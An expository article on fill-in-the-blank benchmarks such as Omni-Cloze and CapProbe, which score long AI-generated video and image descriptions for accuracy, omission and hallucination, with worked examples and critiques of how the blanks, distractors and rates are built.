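# Fill-in-the-blank tests of generated text with a "Not Given" option: measuring omission and hallucination

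## Why long free text is hard to score, and how the test works in outline

A fill-in-the-blank test of generated text measures how much information a long AI-written text gives about its subject, and how much of that information is wrong. The model under test first writes freely, for example a detailed description of a video clip. A second language model, the reader, receives the description but never sees the clip. It also receives a passage about the clip with some words replaced by numbered blanks, and it fills each blank from a short list of answers. The last answer on every list is "Not Given", for details missing from the description. A right choice earns a point, "Not Given" counts as an omission, and a wrong choice counts as a hallucination, meaning a statement that the source (here, the clip) does not support.

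The best-documented test of this kind is Omni-Cloze, which has 69,600 blanks across 2,320 short clips. *Omni-Captioner* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to evaluate models that take in sound and pictures together.

### Two ways to fail

Suppose a clip shows a woman in a green coat unlocking a blue bicycle outside a bakery while a church bell rings. One model writes, "A woman unlocks a bicycle outside a shop." Another writes, "A woman in a green coat unlocks a red bicycle outside a bakery while a dog barks."

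The first description is accurate but omits the coat, the colour of the bicycle, the kind of shop and the bell. The second includes the coat and the bakery, but it also omits the bell, gives the wrong colour for the bicycle and includes a dog that does not exist. A judge asked for a mark out of ten could easily give both a five. Those scores alone would not show that the first model needs to write more and the second needs to check what it writes. A blind person who relied on the first description would know little about the scene, while one who relied on the second would wrongly believe that the bicycle is red.

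Ma and colleagues found that a model omits less when it writes more, but also hallucinates more. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, describe clips with no set length, and plotted two ratios against the length of the descriptions. The detail ratio is the share of the fine-grained information that the description captured. The hallucination ratio is the share of the mentioned details that were wrong. Both rose as the descriptions got longer, a pattern that Ma and colleagues call "co-growth".

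A long text will contain more false statements than a short one even at a steady error rate. The second ratio counts errors per detail mentioned, so its rise means that the error rate itself went up, which suggests that the extra details were less reliable than the basic ones. But the model set its own lengths, so busy clips may have led to longer descriptions and also been harder to describe, and a plot of this kind cannot separate the two explanations. Either way, a developer who rewards detail alone risks getting more errors, and one who punishes errors alone will tend to get short, safe texts.

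### Counting shared words

The older automatic measures do not separate omission from hallucination, and they measure accuracy poorly on long texts. BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr compare a generated text with a reference text, a trusted description of the same source, by the words they share. Researchers designed them to judge machine translations, automatic summaries or captions of about a sentence. There are far more ways to write an accurate description in five hundred words than in nine, so two accurate long descriptions may share few phrases and score poorly against each other. Meanwhile, writing "red" for "blue" changes only one word in five hundred and barely affects the score.

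*AuroraCap* (Chai, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports much lower BLEU scores for long video descriptions than for short ones. The paper's model, also called AuroraCap, scored 21.0 on a version of BLEU that looks for shared runs of up to four words when it wrote one-sentence captions for a standard set of videos. On longer descriptions of a video's background and main subject, it scored 4.06, the highest of the sixteen models compared. Scores were close to zero for the other kinds of description in the paper's collection, including the full-length ones.

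Giving a language model both texts and asking whether the generated one is correct did not work much better. On the full-length descriptions, such a judge passed about 3 per cent of the texts from the most successful model and almost none from several others. Scores this close to zero make it hard to tell a good model from a bad one.

### Short questions

Chai and colleagues therefore broke the comparison into small pieces. Their benchmark, VDC (for Video Detailed Captions), has 1,027 videos with reference texts of about 500 words each, which GPT-4o drafted and people corrected. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, then does three jobs:

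1. It reads the reference text and writes about twenty short questions with their answers. This happens once, so that every model under test faces the same questions.
2. It reads the generated text and answers each question from that text alone.
3. It compares each answer with the correct one, and returns a yes or no and a mark from 0 to 5.

In one example, the question is what kind of surface covers the floor, the correct answer is "carpet", and the answer drawn from the generated text is "Carpeted surface". The judge returns a yes and a score of 5. The accuracy of the generated text is the share of its answers that receive a yes.

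This is a large improvement on counting shared words, since a paraphrase no longer lowers the score. But it can give an omission and a hallucination the same score. In the bicycle example, the question is "What colour is the bicycle?" and the correct answer is blue. The second description yields "red", which the judge marks wrong. The first description does not mention a colour. The instructions ask the answering model for a short, accurate answer but provide no reply for a missing detail, so it must either guess or find its own way of saying that the colour isn't given. Unless the guess happens to be right, the judge marks this wrong too, and both descriptions score zero on the question.

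Ma and colleagues also worry about cost. They count 19 questions per description, each requiring one model call to answer and another to judge, for a total of 38 calls. They are also concerned that errors will accumulate, because a mistake at either step invalidates the result for that question.

### Counting events

The other main rival does report omissions and hallucinations separately. *video-SALMONN 2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) started from 483 videos of 30 to 60 seconds, with human-written descriptions averaging 615 words. GPT-4o split each description into "atomic events", single happenings such as a whale shark moving slowly through the water or a voice speaking a particular sentence. People then refined the lists, which average 34.2 events per video.

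To score a generated text, GPT-3.5 receives the text and the event list and draws up three lists of its own: events that the text misses, events that it describes incorrectly, and events in the text that are absent from the reference list. With N reference events, the two rates are

- missing rate = missing events / N
- hallucination rate = (incorrect events + events absent from the list) / N

and their sum is the total error rate. Some of the results, in per cent:

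| Model | Missing | Hallucination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 56.8 | 8.9 | 65.7 |
| VideoLLaMA 3 | 44.9 | 11.6 | 56.5 |
| Visual base model of video-SALMONN 2 | 23.3 | 27.4 | 50.7 |
| video-SALMONN (the predecessor) | 52.1 | 26.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o, pictures only | 17.0 | 14.2 | 31.2 |
| video-SALMONN 2 | 10.0 | 12.9 | 22.9 |

The second and third rows show why the split is worth having. Their totals are within six points of each other, yet VideoLLaMA 3 mostly leaves things out and the visual base model more often gets things wrong. Tang and colleagues put the first pattern down to short descriptions. An earlier version of their work, *Enhancing Multimodal LLM for Detailed and Accurate Video Captioning* (2024), attributes the base model's higher hallucination rate to longer ones. This agrees with what Ma and colleagues saw in Gemini. It is not a law that binds every model,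 though: the old video-SALMONN did badly on both counts and video-SALMONN 2 did well on both. (The success of video-SALMONN 2 is less of a surprise once one knows that Tang and colleagues trained it on this same metric.)

Ma and colleagues consider event counting inadequate for detailed descriptions, though their review of earlier methods does not explain why. The definitions themselves show two weaknesses. The first is that the hallucination rate divides the number of false statements by the number of reference events, rather than by the number of statements in the generated text. Suppose a video has 34 reference events, and two generated texts each get one statement in ten wrong. The first text makes 20 statements, 2 of them false, so its hallucination rate is 2/34, or 6 per cent. The second makes 60 statements, 6 of them false, so its rate is 6/34, or 18 per cent. The longer text's rate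 is three times as high, although the same share of its statements is false.

The other, more serious weakness is that any event in the generated text that is missing from the reference list counts as a hallucination, even if it happened. If a cat was asleep in the bakery window and the annotators did not write it down, a model that reports the cat gets a lower score. The penalty is largest for the models that detect the most events.

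The score also depends on what GPT-3.5 counts as an event in the generated text and on which loose matches it accepts. To allow for some noise, Tang and colleagues discarded pairs of descriptions with close scores when they used the metric to pick the better description in each pair for training.

### From Taylor's blanks to a reading model

Omni-Cloze takes its form from the "cloze procedure", which Wilson L. Taylor proposed in *Journalism Quarterly* in 1953 to measure how readable prose is. He took the word from "closure", the Gestalt psychology term for the mind's habit of completing a broken figure, such as a circle with a gap. *Seventy Years of Cloze Testing* (Špetla and Foltýnek, 2026) describes the standard version. The tester deletes words from a passage of about 300 words at a regular interval, often every fifth, seventh or twelfth. People guess the missing words, and only the original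 word counts as correct. The more blanks people restore, the more readable the passage.

Taylor wanted words to be deleted mechanically, so that the blanks would be a fair sample of all the kinds of words in the text. He contrasted this with the classroom exercise in which a teacher removes chosen words to check particular facts (quoted in Matuschak's 2022 notes on Taylor's paper). Later researchers who cared more about the reader than the passage began choosing which words to delete, and called this "rational deletion". By Taylor's standard, Omni-Cloze is closer to the classroom exercise than to a cloze test, because its blanks fall on facts that someone could see or hear in the clip.

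The new test also differs from Taylor's in three other ways. In Taylor's test, a person has only the damaged passage and what they already know. In the new test, the reader is a language model, and it can also consult a second text, which is the one being scored. The reader and the passage stay the same for every tested model, so a difference in results should come from the generated texts.

The next step is to list possible answers for each blank. Taylor's scorers could insist on the exact word because they only had to compare it with the original. If a model filled the blanks in its own words, the test would again need VDC's third step, in which a judge decides whether "carpeted surface" means "carpet". With lettered options, a program can compare the letters, and "Not Given" can be one of the options.

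The last change concerns guessing. Taylor was measuring how well people could predict a missing word from its surroundings, so he wanted good guesses. The psychologist John Carroll and other critics later complained that the immediate context gave away too much. Carroll argued in 1971 that people could score even on meaningless material as long as the grammatical cues remained. Most of the experiments that Špetla and Foltýnek reviewed, however, found that scores also depend on context beyond the sentence. In a test of generated text, any blank that the reader can fill from the passage alone is a problem, because the description gets credit for something it never mentioned.

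### One pass through the test

The bicycle clip is enough to show the whole procedure. The reference text reads: "A woman in a green coat unlocks a blue bicycle outside a bakery while a church bell rings." The test-maker removes three details:

> A woman in a green coat unlocks a [1] bicycle outside a [2] while a [3] rings.

The options for each blank are the correct answer, three distractors (plausible wrong answers) and "Not Given". The reader gets this passage, the options and the second description: "A woman in a green coat unlocks a red bicycle outside a bakery while a dog barks."

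| Blank | Options | Reader's choice | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | black, blue, red, white, Not Given | red | hallucination |
| 2 | bank, bakery, florist, pharmacy, Not Given | bakery | correct |
| 3 | phone, car alarm, church bell, kitchen timer, Not Given | Not Given | omission |

The description gets one blank out of three right, with one omission and one hallucination. A careful reader of the other description, about a woman, a bicycle and a shop, would choose "Not Given" three times, which gives no correct answers but no hallucinations. The test therefore distinguishes two descriptions that both scored five out of ten.

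A real passage in Omni-Cloze works the same way, but it has about thirty blanks in about 445 words, and the reader fills them all in one call. For a clip from a bowling broadcast, the reader used one generated text and correctly chose "Bayside Bowl" as the venue. It chose "Not Given" for the speed of a ball, which the screen showed as 18.6 miles per hour, and it put one team's total at 136 when the scoreboard showed 146.

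The blanks come from the reference text, which people have checked against the clip. The test leaves the generated text whole and uses it only as evidence for filling in the blanks, so it does not have to resemble the reference text in wording, order or length. A model that writes a thousand words is tested on the same thirty blanks as a model that writes fifty words. A true detail that the reference text lacks, like the cat in the window, does not lower the score, and neither does a false detail that no blank covers, like the barking dog in the example.

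## Writing the passage, the blanks and the options

A description gains or loses points only on the details that the test-makers turned into blanks, so their choices determine much of what a score means.

### From clip to passage

Ma and colleagues took the clips for Omni-Cloze from FineVideo, a public collection of videos. They cut a self-contained segment of 10 to 60 seconds from each video. AI models then wrote three detailed descriptions of each segment: one of the pictures, one of the sound, and one of both together.

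The descriptions came from Omni-Detective, a system in which a language model acts as a detective who has not seen the clip. Asking one model for a long description would have given a poor starting point, because models make more mistakes when they write at length. The detective sends one question at a time, such as "What language is being spoken?", to other models that can see or hear the clip. It can also use tools that transcribe speech or read on-screen text. Its instructions warn that these models make mistakes, so it has to compare their answers and look into contradictions before it writes anything.

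This does not remove every error. With more rounds of questions, the detective's descriptions kept gaining correct details, but the error rate stopped falling after five or six rounds. The tools got some details wrong however often the detective asked.

A language model then compares the three descriptions, resolves their conflicts and merges them into a single text. Professional annotators compare that text with the clip and correct any remaining errors, including events placed at the wrong point in the story. The corrected version is the reference text.

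In another call, a language model removes 30 details from the reference text and writes three distractors for each. At least 8 of the blanks must depend on the pictures alone, at least 8 on the sound alone, and at least 4 on both. For example, in the passage for a clip about vegan street food, one blank replaces the sound heard as a topping falls onto a burger. People check the blanks before they go into the benchmark.

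The finished passages have roughly one blank for every fifteen words. In a slightly larger version of the benchmark, with 2,340 clips, passages average 13.0 visual blanks, 11.5 audio blanks and 5.5 that need both. Each passage therefore uses several hundred words to describe a clip that lasts 34 seconds on average.

### Rules for blanks and distractors

The model that writes the blanks works under a set of rules. The instructions mostly leave out the reasons, but the purpose of each rule is fairly clear:

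| Rule | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Every blank removes something that a person could see or hear in the clip | A blank for the year in which a bowler turned professional would test knowledge of bowling |
| No exact timestamps or durations | Few descriptions mention that a bell rang at 14 seconds, so nearly every model would lose the point |
| Distractors are of the same type as the answer | If the options for a bicycle's colour were "blue", "bakery", "Tuesday" and "seven", the reader would not need the description |
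| Distractors would tempt someone who only half understood the clip | Nobody describes a bicycle as transparent, so that option would never catch a mistake |
| General context must not give the answer away | In "she unlocks the bicycle with a [1]", most people would guess "key" |

The bowling passage has some very good distractors. The broadcast shows that one player, Jakob Butturff, bowled at 18.6 miles per hour with the ball spinning at 533 revolutions per minute. The wrong options for these two blanks include 19.3 and 454, the figures for his opponent, Kyle Sherman. A model that attributes Sherman's figures to Butturff will choose them, and a test that used random numbers as wrong options would probably miss the mistake.

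But a distractor also has to be false, and a close one can easily be true. In the vegan food clip, a man says he tosses peanuts with tamari, and the options are soy sauce, miso, mirin and tamari. Tamari is a kind of soy sauce, so a description that mentions soy sauce is vague but not wrong. A reader that relies on it will still tend to choose "soy sauce", which is scored as a hallucination.

A similar problem affects the blank for the logo on Sherman's sleeve. The correct answer is "STORM" and one distractor is "Turbo", but the passage mentions a Turbo logo elsewhere on the same shirt. If a model's output mentions a Turbo logo without saying where it is, the statement is true, but the reader may still choose the distractor.

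Blanks about things that did not happen are worse. In a passage about a woman visiting a *Dragon Ball Z* restaurant, the restroom scene includes the sentence "No [22] sounds are heard", and the options are a dripping tap, a hand dryer, a sink and a toilet. If the room was quiet, all four answers may be correct, but only "toilet" earns the point. Descriptions also rarely list the sounds that a clip lacks, so almost any model will get "Not Given" here, regardless of how well it recognizes sounds.

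The rule about perceptible facts is also hard to apply. The same passage has a blank for the character on a mural, and the answer is Goku, the hero of the cartoon. The face is visible, but only someone who knows the cartoon can name it. Recognition always needs some knowledge, and the instructions do not specify how much is acceptable. The rule about guessing does not always hold either. In the bowling passage, the words after the blank for "strike" mention all ten pins going down, so a reader can guess the answer.

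Some faults in these examples got past both the written rules and the human check. The examples come from three of the 2,320 passages, so they cannot show how common such faults are.

Even perfect distractors would not cover every possible mistake. If the options are black, blue, red and white and the generated text describes the bicycle as orange, no option matches.

### How the choice of blanks sets the weights

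Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of blanks, so a fact's weight is the share of blanks that depend on it.

In the bowling clip, the crowd chants "Sherman, Sherman, Sherman". The passage has a separate blank for each word, and all three have the same options and answer. With 32 blanks in the passage (two more than the quota), the chant accounts for more than 9 per cent of the clip's marks, as much as the venue, the result of the first shot and the players' celebration combined. Someone who wanted to know what happened in the clip would surely consider the chant less important.

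Three blanks in 69,600 cannot noticeably affect a model's overall score. If repetition were common, chants, choruses and catchphrases would give extra marks to models that are good at transcribing speech. The instructions for writing the blanks contain no rule against asking for the same fact twice.

The quotas also set weights, this time deliberately. Without them, the model that writes the blanks might write almost all of them about the pictures, and a system that ignored the sound could score well. Because at least 8 of the 30 blanks are reserved for sound, it accounts for at least 27 per cent of the marks on every clip.

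The drawback is that some clips don't have eight interesting things to hear. In the restaurant clip, the main sound is a dance track, and nine of the thirty blanks are about how the music is put together, including its drum pattern, time signature, type of synthesiser and ending. Only one blank is about the restaurant's theme, *Dragon Ball Z*, and identifying it earns the same mark as identifying a "supersaw" (a thick, buzzing synthesiser sound). The score therefore reflects details useful to a music producer more than what someone looking for a place to eat would want to know.

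Picking the details at random avoids such judgements. Liu, Xie and colleagues did this in *What Is a Good Caption?* (2025). They asked three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen-VL-Max) to list the objects in each image. A fourth model merged the lists, and the researchers drew one object at random. They scored each generated description on whether it mentioned that object and got it right. Annotators could only mark the chosen object as correct or incorrect, because replacing it would have let their preferences affect the choice.

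Taylor deleted words mechanically for a similar reason. Asking about one random object shows very little about a single description, but over the nearly 1,000 images that Liu and colleagues collected for each type of detail, the average should approach the result of asking about every object on the lists.

The method is not fully neutral, because it can never select an object that all three models missed. It also gives every listed object the same chance, so a doorknob is as likely to be selected as the house it belongs to. That is reasonable for measuring how much a model identifies in general, but it makes the score a poor measure of whether the model identified what matters. Omni-Cloze instead favors important details, since its instructions call for "important factual points" and a language model selects which points qualify.

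### Separate questions instead of a passage

*CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests descriptions of still images with separate multiple-choice questions instead of a passage. The reader can again decline to answer when the description lacks the detail.

They began with 664 images, chosen to cover 37 broad subjects and 219 narrower ones. Software divided each image into regions, covering both objects and background such as sky and walls. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from February 2026, then filled in a structured record for every region, with details such as its position, colours, materials and visible text. From these records, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote as many questions as they could in ten categories, such as counting, camera angle and spatial position.

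This produced far more questions than the benchmark finally kept:

| Stage | Images | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the two models | 664 | 50,902 |
| After removing near-duplicates from different regions of an image | 664 | 47,634 |
| After removing near-duplicates within a region | 664 | 39,127 |
| After balancing the subjects | 346 | 26,062 |
| After human checking | 346 | 25,650 |

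To find near-duplicates, Huang and colleagues used a model that converts each question and its options into a list of numbers representing their meaning. They measured the similarity of two questions by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. After checking a sample by hand, they treated two questions as duplicates if their similarity was above 0.90 for different regions or above 0.85 for the same region. They kept the earlier question of each pair, or both if the correct answers differed.

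The filter removed 23 per cent of the questions, which shows how often models repeat themselves when told to write as many questions as possible. It would probably have caught the three "Sherman" blanks, which share the same options, answer and nearly all their context. But it cannot fully correct the weighting, because CapProbe's accuracy pools all questions, and a region with a lot to ask about, such as a patterned shirt, still counts for more than a plain wall.

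Balancing removed even more. The researchers kept at most five images for each of the narrower subjects, and usually only one or two.

Three annotators then spent about 200 hours comparing the remaining questions with the images. They could accept, edit or delete each one, and an expert reviewed all the edits and a random 5 per cent of the accepted questions. The annotators deleted 412 questions, or 1.6 per cent. Huang and colleagues do not report how many needed editing, so we cannot tell how many were right from the start. The annotators had an average of only about 28 seconds per question to check the answer, the wording and the distractors, and to look for repeats.

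The finished benchmark has about 74 questions per image, compared with 30 blanks per clip in Omni-Cloze. But each question has to identify its object without any surrounding text. Because an image may contain several dogs, the instructions for writing the questions require a description like the harness on the English bulldog between the orange bin and the woman in yellow, rather than just "the dog's harness".

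A passage makes this much easier. Once it has introduced Butturff and Sherman, a short phrase is enough to show which of them a blank is about. A passage can also follow a sequence of events. The bowling passage has two blanks for where the rumble of the ball comes from, one for each player's shot, and the surrounding story shows which shot each blank is about. With separate questions, that context would have to be repeated in each one.

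A passage also takes fewer calls than separate questions. Omni-Cloze uses one call per clip, so a full run takes 2,320 calls. CapProbe's reader answers one question at a time and receives the whole description again with each, so a full run takes 25,650 calls for each tested model, even though Omni-Cloze has nearly three times as many items.

The blanks in a passage are less independent than separate questions. CapProbe's reader sees each question on its own, so it cannot use one as a clue to another. In a passage, the words around one blank can help with the next, and a single misunderstanding can spoil several answers. If the reader confuses the two bowlers, it may get the speed, the spin and the shirt wrong, and the test will count three hallucinations in a description that contained none.

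A passage is also harder to repair. An annotator can delete a bad question from CapProbe without affecting the others. Removing a bad blank from a passage means either rewriting the sentence or putting the missing word back, where it may become a clue to another blank.

### Errors in the reference text

Errors in the underlying text affect both formats. The restaurant passage opens by calling the clip "a vertical smartphone video". A blank near the end covers how the woman, who is filming herself in a mirror, holds her phone, and the listed answer is "horizontally". A phone held sideways normally records a wide picture, so either the opening or the answer is probably wrong, unless someone cropped or rotated the footage.

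Suppose the reference text gets the phone's orientation wrong and the answer key repeats the mistake. A model that correctly describes the phone as upright will lead the reader to choose "vertically", and the test will record a hallucination, the worst label. A model that doesn't mention the phone will be marked only for an omission, and one that makes the same mistake as the reference text will earn a point.

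Errors of this kind distort the hallucination rate more than the accuracy. Suppose a model describes half of the details in every clip and never makes a mistake, but 2 per cent of the blanks have a wrong answer listed as correct and the true one among the distractors. The model will have described about half of the details those blanks test, so the reader will pick a "wrong" answer on 1 per cent of all blanks. Accuracy drops only from 50 to 49 per cent. The measured hallucination rate rises from zero to 1 per cent, which matters more because most models have rates in single figures on Omni-Cloze.

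Both benchmarks start from text that AI models wrote, so their errors may not affect similar models in similar ways, as random errors would. Gemini, GPT-4o and Qwen models were among those that Omni-Detective could query, and models from the same families later took the test. If a model misreads a sign in the same way as the queried model from its family did, and the annotators don't notice, it will get credit for the mistake.

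### When the question-writer also takes the test

A model that writes the questions can have an advantage even if every answer is correct. Models differ in what they tend to mention. If one regularly notes materials and camera angles, it will probably write questions about them, and its own descriptions will contain the answers. Human checking does little about this, because annotators see only the questions that were written and have no reason to look for missing ones.

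Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all of CapProbe's records and some of its questions, and it also came first among the thirteen models tested, with an accuracy of 68.7 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus was second with 63.1 per cent. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the wording, the choice of details and the style of the distractors may all favour Gemini, and they treat its lead as a result under these conditions.

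GPT-5.5 also wrote questions but came second to last, with 47.5 per cent, so writing questions doesn't guarantee a good score. However, it worked from Gemini's records, so Gemini had already selected the details it could ask about. GPT-5.5 also wrote much shorter descriptions, averaging 222 tokens (words or pieces of words) against Gemini's 561, and a short text has room for fewer answers, whoever wrote the questions.

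Length does not explain all of Gemini's lead, though. Qwen3.5-122B wrote almost as much, at 553 tokens per image, and scored 61.1 per cent. The remaining gap of nearly eight points could come from Gemini's better visual perception, its familiarity with the questions, or both. Questions based on another company's records would help separate these explanations, but Huang and colleagues leave that to future work.

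The link is closer still in Omni-Cloze. Ma and colleagues also trained their own model, Omni-Captioner, on descriptions from Omni-Detective, the same system that drafted the reference texts. The training clips with both sound and pictures came from the same video collection as the benchmark's clips. Omni-Captioner was therefore trained on thousands of examples of the kind of detail the benchmark asks about. It finished first on Omni-Cloze, more than ten points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

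Results on questions written by others give some idea of how much this helped. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4o answer four existing sets of questions about videos, using only the descriptions that each model wrote. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat their own model, Omni-Captioner, on all four, for example by 75.0 to 67.1 per cent on Video-MME. Omni-Captioner scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Omni-Cloze, which is what one would expect if Ma and colleagues' benchmark favoured their own model.

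Differences between the tests may also explain this. Those question sets put more weight on reasoning and on following a story, and Video-MME includes videos of up to an hour. Omni-Cloze tests small details in short clips, which Omni-Captioner was trained to describe, in descriptions that average 1,125 words. Omni-Captioner also set a new record on VDC, whose detailed questions came from a Llama model that had no part in Omni-Detective. It is therefore probably very good at detail, but its lead over Gemini on Omni-Cloze is likely larger than it would be if the blanks had been written from an independent description of the same clips.

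## How the reader chooses, and the three rates that result

Scoring a description means counting the reader's choices, which depend on what the description contains and how far the reader may go beyond its exact words.

### The reader's instructions

For each blank, the reader sees four specific answers, lettered A to D, and "Not Given" as option E. The instructions in Omni-Cloze amount to four rules:

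- If the description mentions the detail, choose the matching option.
- If the description does not mention it, and the reader cannot reasonably infer it, choose E.
- Rely on general knowledge only when there is a strong reason to do so.
- Do not guess unless the information is "fully certain".

For each blank, the reader gives the letter and wording of the option it chose, and it is not allowed to explain the choice. A program can mark these replies instantly, but they don't show why the reader chose one option over another.

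The reader can easily choose blue if a description mentions a blue bicycle, or E if it mentions no colour. The choice is harder when a description implies a detail without stating it. The instructions give one example of an acceptable inference, which is that the sound of a V10 engine can suggest a roadster, an open-topped sports car. The example is odd because V10 engines have also powered saloons and pickup trucks, and the sound of an engine doesn't reveal whether the car has a roof, so the inference is plausible but far from certain. A reader that follows the example will fill more blanks than one that follows the rule about certainty.

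Suppose a description of the bicycle clip says that the woman comes out of a shop with a warm loaf under her arm, but doesn't say that the shop is a bakery. A lenient reader would choose "bakery", and the description would earn a point. A strict reader would choose "Not Given", which counts as an omission. If the shop were a café and "bakery" were a distractor, the lenient reader's choice would count as a hallucination, even though the description contained no false statement.

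Forbidding all inference would not work either. One blank in the bowling passage has the options strike, spare, split and gutter. A description in which the first ball knocks down all ten pins gives the answer without using the word "strike", so this should not count as an omission.

CapProbe, the test of still-image descriptions, has stricter instructions. Its reader must use only the information in the description, ignore outside knowledge and "not infer details not explicitly mentioned". Taken literally, this would rule out inferring a strike from ten fallen pins. A language model will presumably treat "strike" as a paraphrase, so it still has to decide where rewording ends and inference begins. But the stricter wording should make it choose the fifth option, "Not mentioned / Cannot be determined", more often. For that reason alone, a not-given rate of 40 per cent on CapProbe does not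 mean the same as that rate on the other benchmark.

The Omni-Cloze rules also do not cover mistakes that match none of the options, such as a description that calls the bicycle orange when orange is not an option. The description does mention a colour, so the condition for choosing E is not met. The reader can still choose E, in which case the mistake is counted as an omission, or settle for red, in which case it is counted as a hallucination.

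"Not Given" is never the right answer to a blank, because every blank comes from a detail that the reference text contains. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), a different team from Omni-Cloze's, state this rule in *ACE-Cap* for their five-option questions about sound recordings. A model therefore cannot earn points by leaving things out, and an empty description has an accuracy of zero.

### From choices to rates

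Each of the N blanks ends up in one of three groups: R right choices, G "Not Given" answers and W wrong choices. Dividing each number by N gives the test's three rates:

- accuracy = R / N
- not-given rate = G / N
- wrong-choice rate = W / N

They always add up to 100 per cent. In Omni-Cloze, the wrong-choice rate goes by the name "hallucination rate".

The wrong-choice rate compares the wrong answers with all the blanks, including those for which the description supplied nothing. It therefore tends to fall when a model writes less, and an empty description gets a perfect zero. To find out how reliable the supplied details are, one has to leave out the "Not Given" answers:

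- error among answered blanks = W / (R + W)

For an empty description this has no value at all, because R + W is zero.

Huang and colleagues built this distinction into CapProbe. They report the share of questions that the reader answers, (R + W) / N, under the name Coverage. They also report the accuracy on those questions, R / (R + W), as Effective Accuracy. Multiplying the two gives the ordinary accuracy, because R + W cancels out:

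(R + W) / N × R / (R + W) = R / N

The same works for wrong choices:

(R + W) / N × W / (R + W) = W / N

A wrong-choice rate can double either because the descriptions cover twice as many blanks with the same reliability, which most users would welcome, or because they cover the same number with twice as many errors.

In the bowling passage, for example, the reader filled 19 of the 32 blanks correctly, chose "Not Given" for 9 and got 4 wrong.

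| Measure | Calculation | Result | Name in CapProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19 / 32 | 59.4% | Overall Accuracy |
| Not-given rate | 9 / 32 | 28.1% | Uncertain Ratio |
| Wrong-choice rate | 4 / 32 | 12.5% | (none) |
| Share answered | 23 / 32 | 71.9% | Coverage |
| Accuracy when answered | 19 / 23 | 82.6% | Effective Accuracy |
| Error among answered blanks | 4 / 23 | 17.4% | (none) |

The reader chose wrongly on four blanks: the crowd's first chant, the logo on Kyle Sherman's sleeve, the leg he kicks up as he releases the ball, and the team total (136 instead of 146). The logo blank is doubtful because a true statement about Sherman's shirt may have misled the reader. If the reader had chosen "Not Given" there, the error rate among answered blanks would have been 3 out of 22, or 13.6 per cent. One faulty blank can therefore change the rate for a single clip by almost four points.

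The passage also shows why accuracy alone is not enough to tell one kind of failure from another. The reader correctly filled six of the twelve blanks that depend on the pictures, and three of the six that need both pictures and sound. Accuracy is 50 per cent in both groups, but the reader answered "Not Given" for all the visual blanks it missed and chose a wrong option for all the combined ones.

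Ma and colleagues published the reader's choices for this passage in a table and in a marked-up copy of the text, and the two versions differ on two blanks. In the table, the reader chose "Not Given" for the tournament where Jakob Butturff finished second (the U.S. Open) and correctly identified the song from the stands. In the marked-up copy, the reader correctly identified the tournament and chose "Not Given" for the song. The totals are the same in both, but the visual score is six out of twelve in the table and seven in the marked-up copy, while the sound score is ten out of fourteen in the table and nine in the marked-up copy.

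A similar mismatch in the *Dragon Ball Z* restaurant passage does change the totals. The woman calls the restroom "pretty wild". The reader's choice is "cool", which is wrong, in the marked-up copy, but "Not Given" in the table. The reader therefore made one wrong choice in thirty blanks according to the copy and none according to the table. These mismatches are probably slips in preparing the examples, and a few blanks could not affect the results for the whole benchmark.

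In the vegan food passage, the reader got 12 blanks right and 2 wrong, and chose "Not Given" for 16. The wrong-choice rate is 6.7 per cent, about half that of the bowling passage, mostly because the description covered fewer of the blanks. The error among answered blanks is 2 out of 14, or 14.3 per cent, not much better than the bowling passage's 17.4 per cent.

### The original Omni-Cloze results

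The same thing happens across the whole benchmark. Ma and colleagues tested eight models that take in both sound and pictures. The following figures are percentages for the version with 2,340 clips and 70,200 blanks. The last column is the published wrong-choice rate divided by the sum of that rate and the accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Not given | Wrong choice | Error among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
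| Omni-Captioner | 53.5 | 37.7 | 8.8 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.0 | 56.9 | 4.1 | 9.5 |
| video-SALMONN 2 | 33.6 | 61.5 | 4.9 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.3 | 68.3 | 3.4 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.9 | 68.3 | 3.8 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 12.9 | 85.1 | 1.9 | 12.8 |
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 4.8 | 94.3 | 0.9 | 15.8 |
| video-SALMONN | 2.5 | 96.7 | 0.8 | 24.2 |

"Not Given" was by far the most common reason for losing a point. Omni-Captioner had the fewest "Not Given" answers, but it still lost more than four times as many blanks to them as to wrong choices. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ratio was about fourteen to one.

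The old video-SALMONN has the lowest wrong-choice rate, 0.8 per cent, so it would come first in a ranking by "hallucination rate". But its descriptions gave the reader an answer for only 3.3 per cent of the blanks, about one per clip, and nearly a quarter of those answers were wrong, the highest share of any model.

The wrong-choice column rises almost in step with accuracy, so it mostly reflects how much the descriptions cover. The error among answered blanks is highest for the weakest models and tends to fall as accuracy rises, though Omni-Captioner is an exception.

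Omni-Captioner's wrong-choice rate is more than twice that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ma and colleagues consider this a natural consequence of less abstention and richer detail, citing their finding that detail and hallucination grow together. That explains only part of the gap. Omni-Captioner's descriptions gave the reader an answer for 62.3 per cent of the blanks. If those answers had been wrong as often as Gemini's, 9.5 per cent of the time, the wrong-choice rate would have been about 5.9 per cent. So of the 4.7 percentage points between the two models, roughly 1.8 come from covering more blanks and 2.9 from being wrong more often on the blanks covered.

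This doesn't prove that Omni-Captioner describes the same details less accurately, because its additional answers may concern harder ones, such as small lettering in the background, that Gemini left out. Comparing the models only on blanks that both covered would help settle this, but that requires the reader's choice for each blank, not just the totals.

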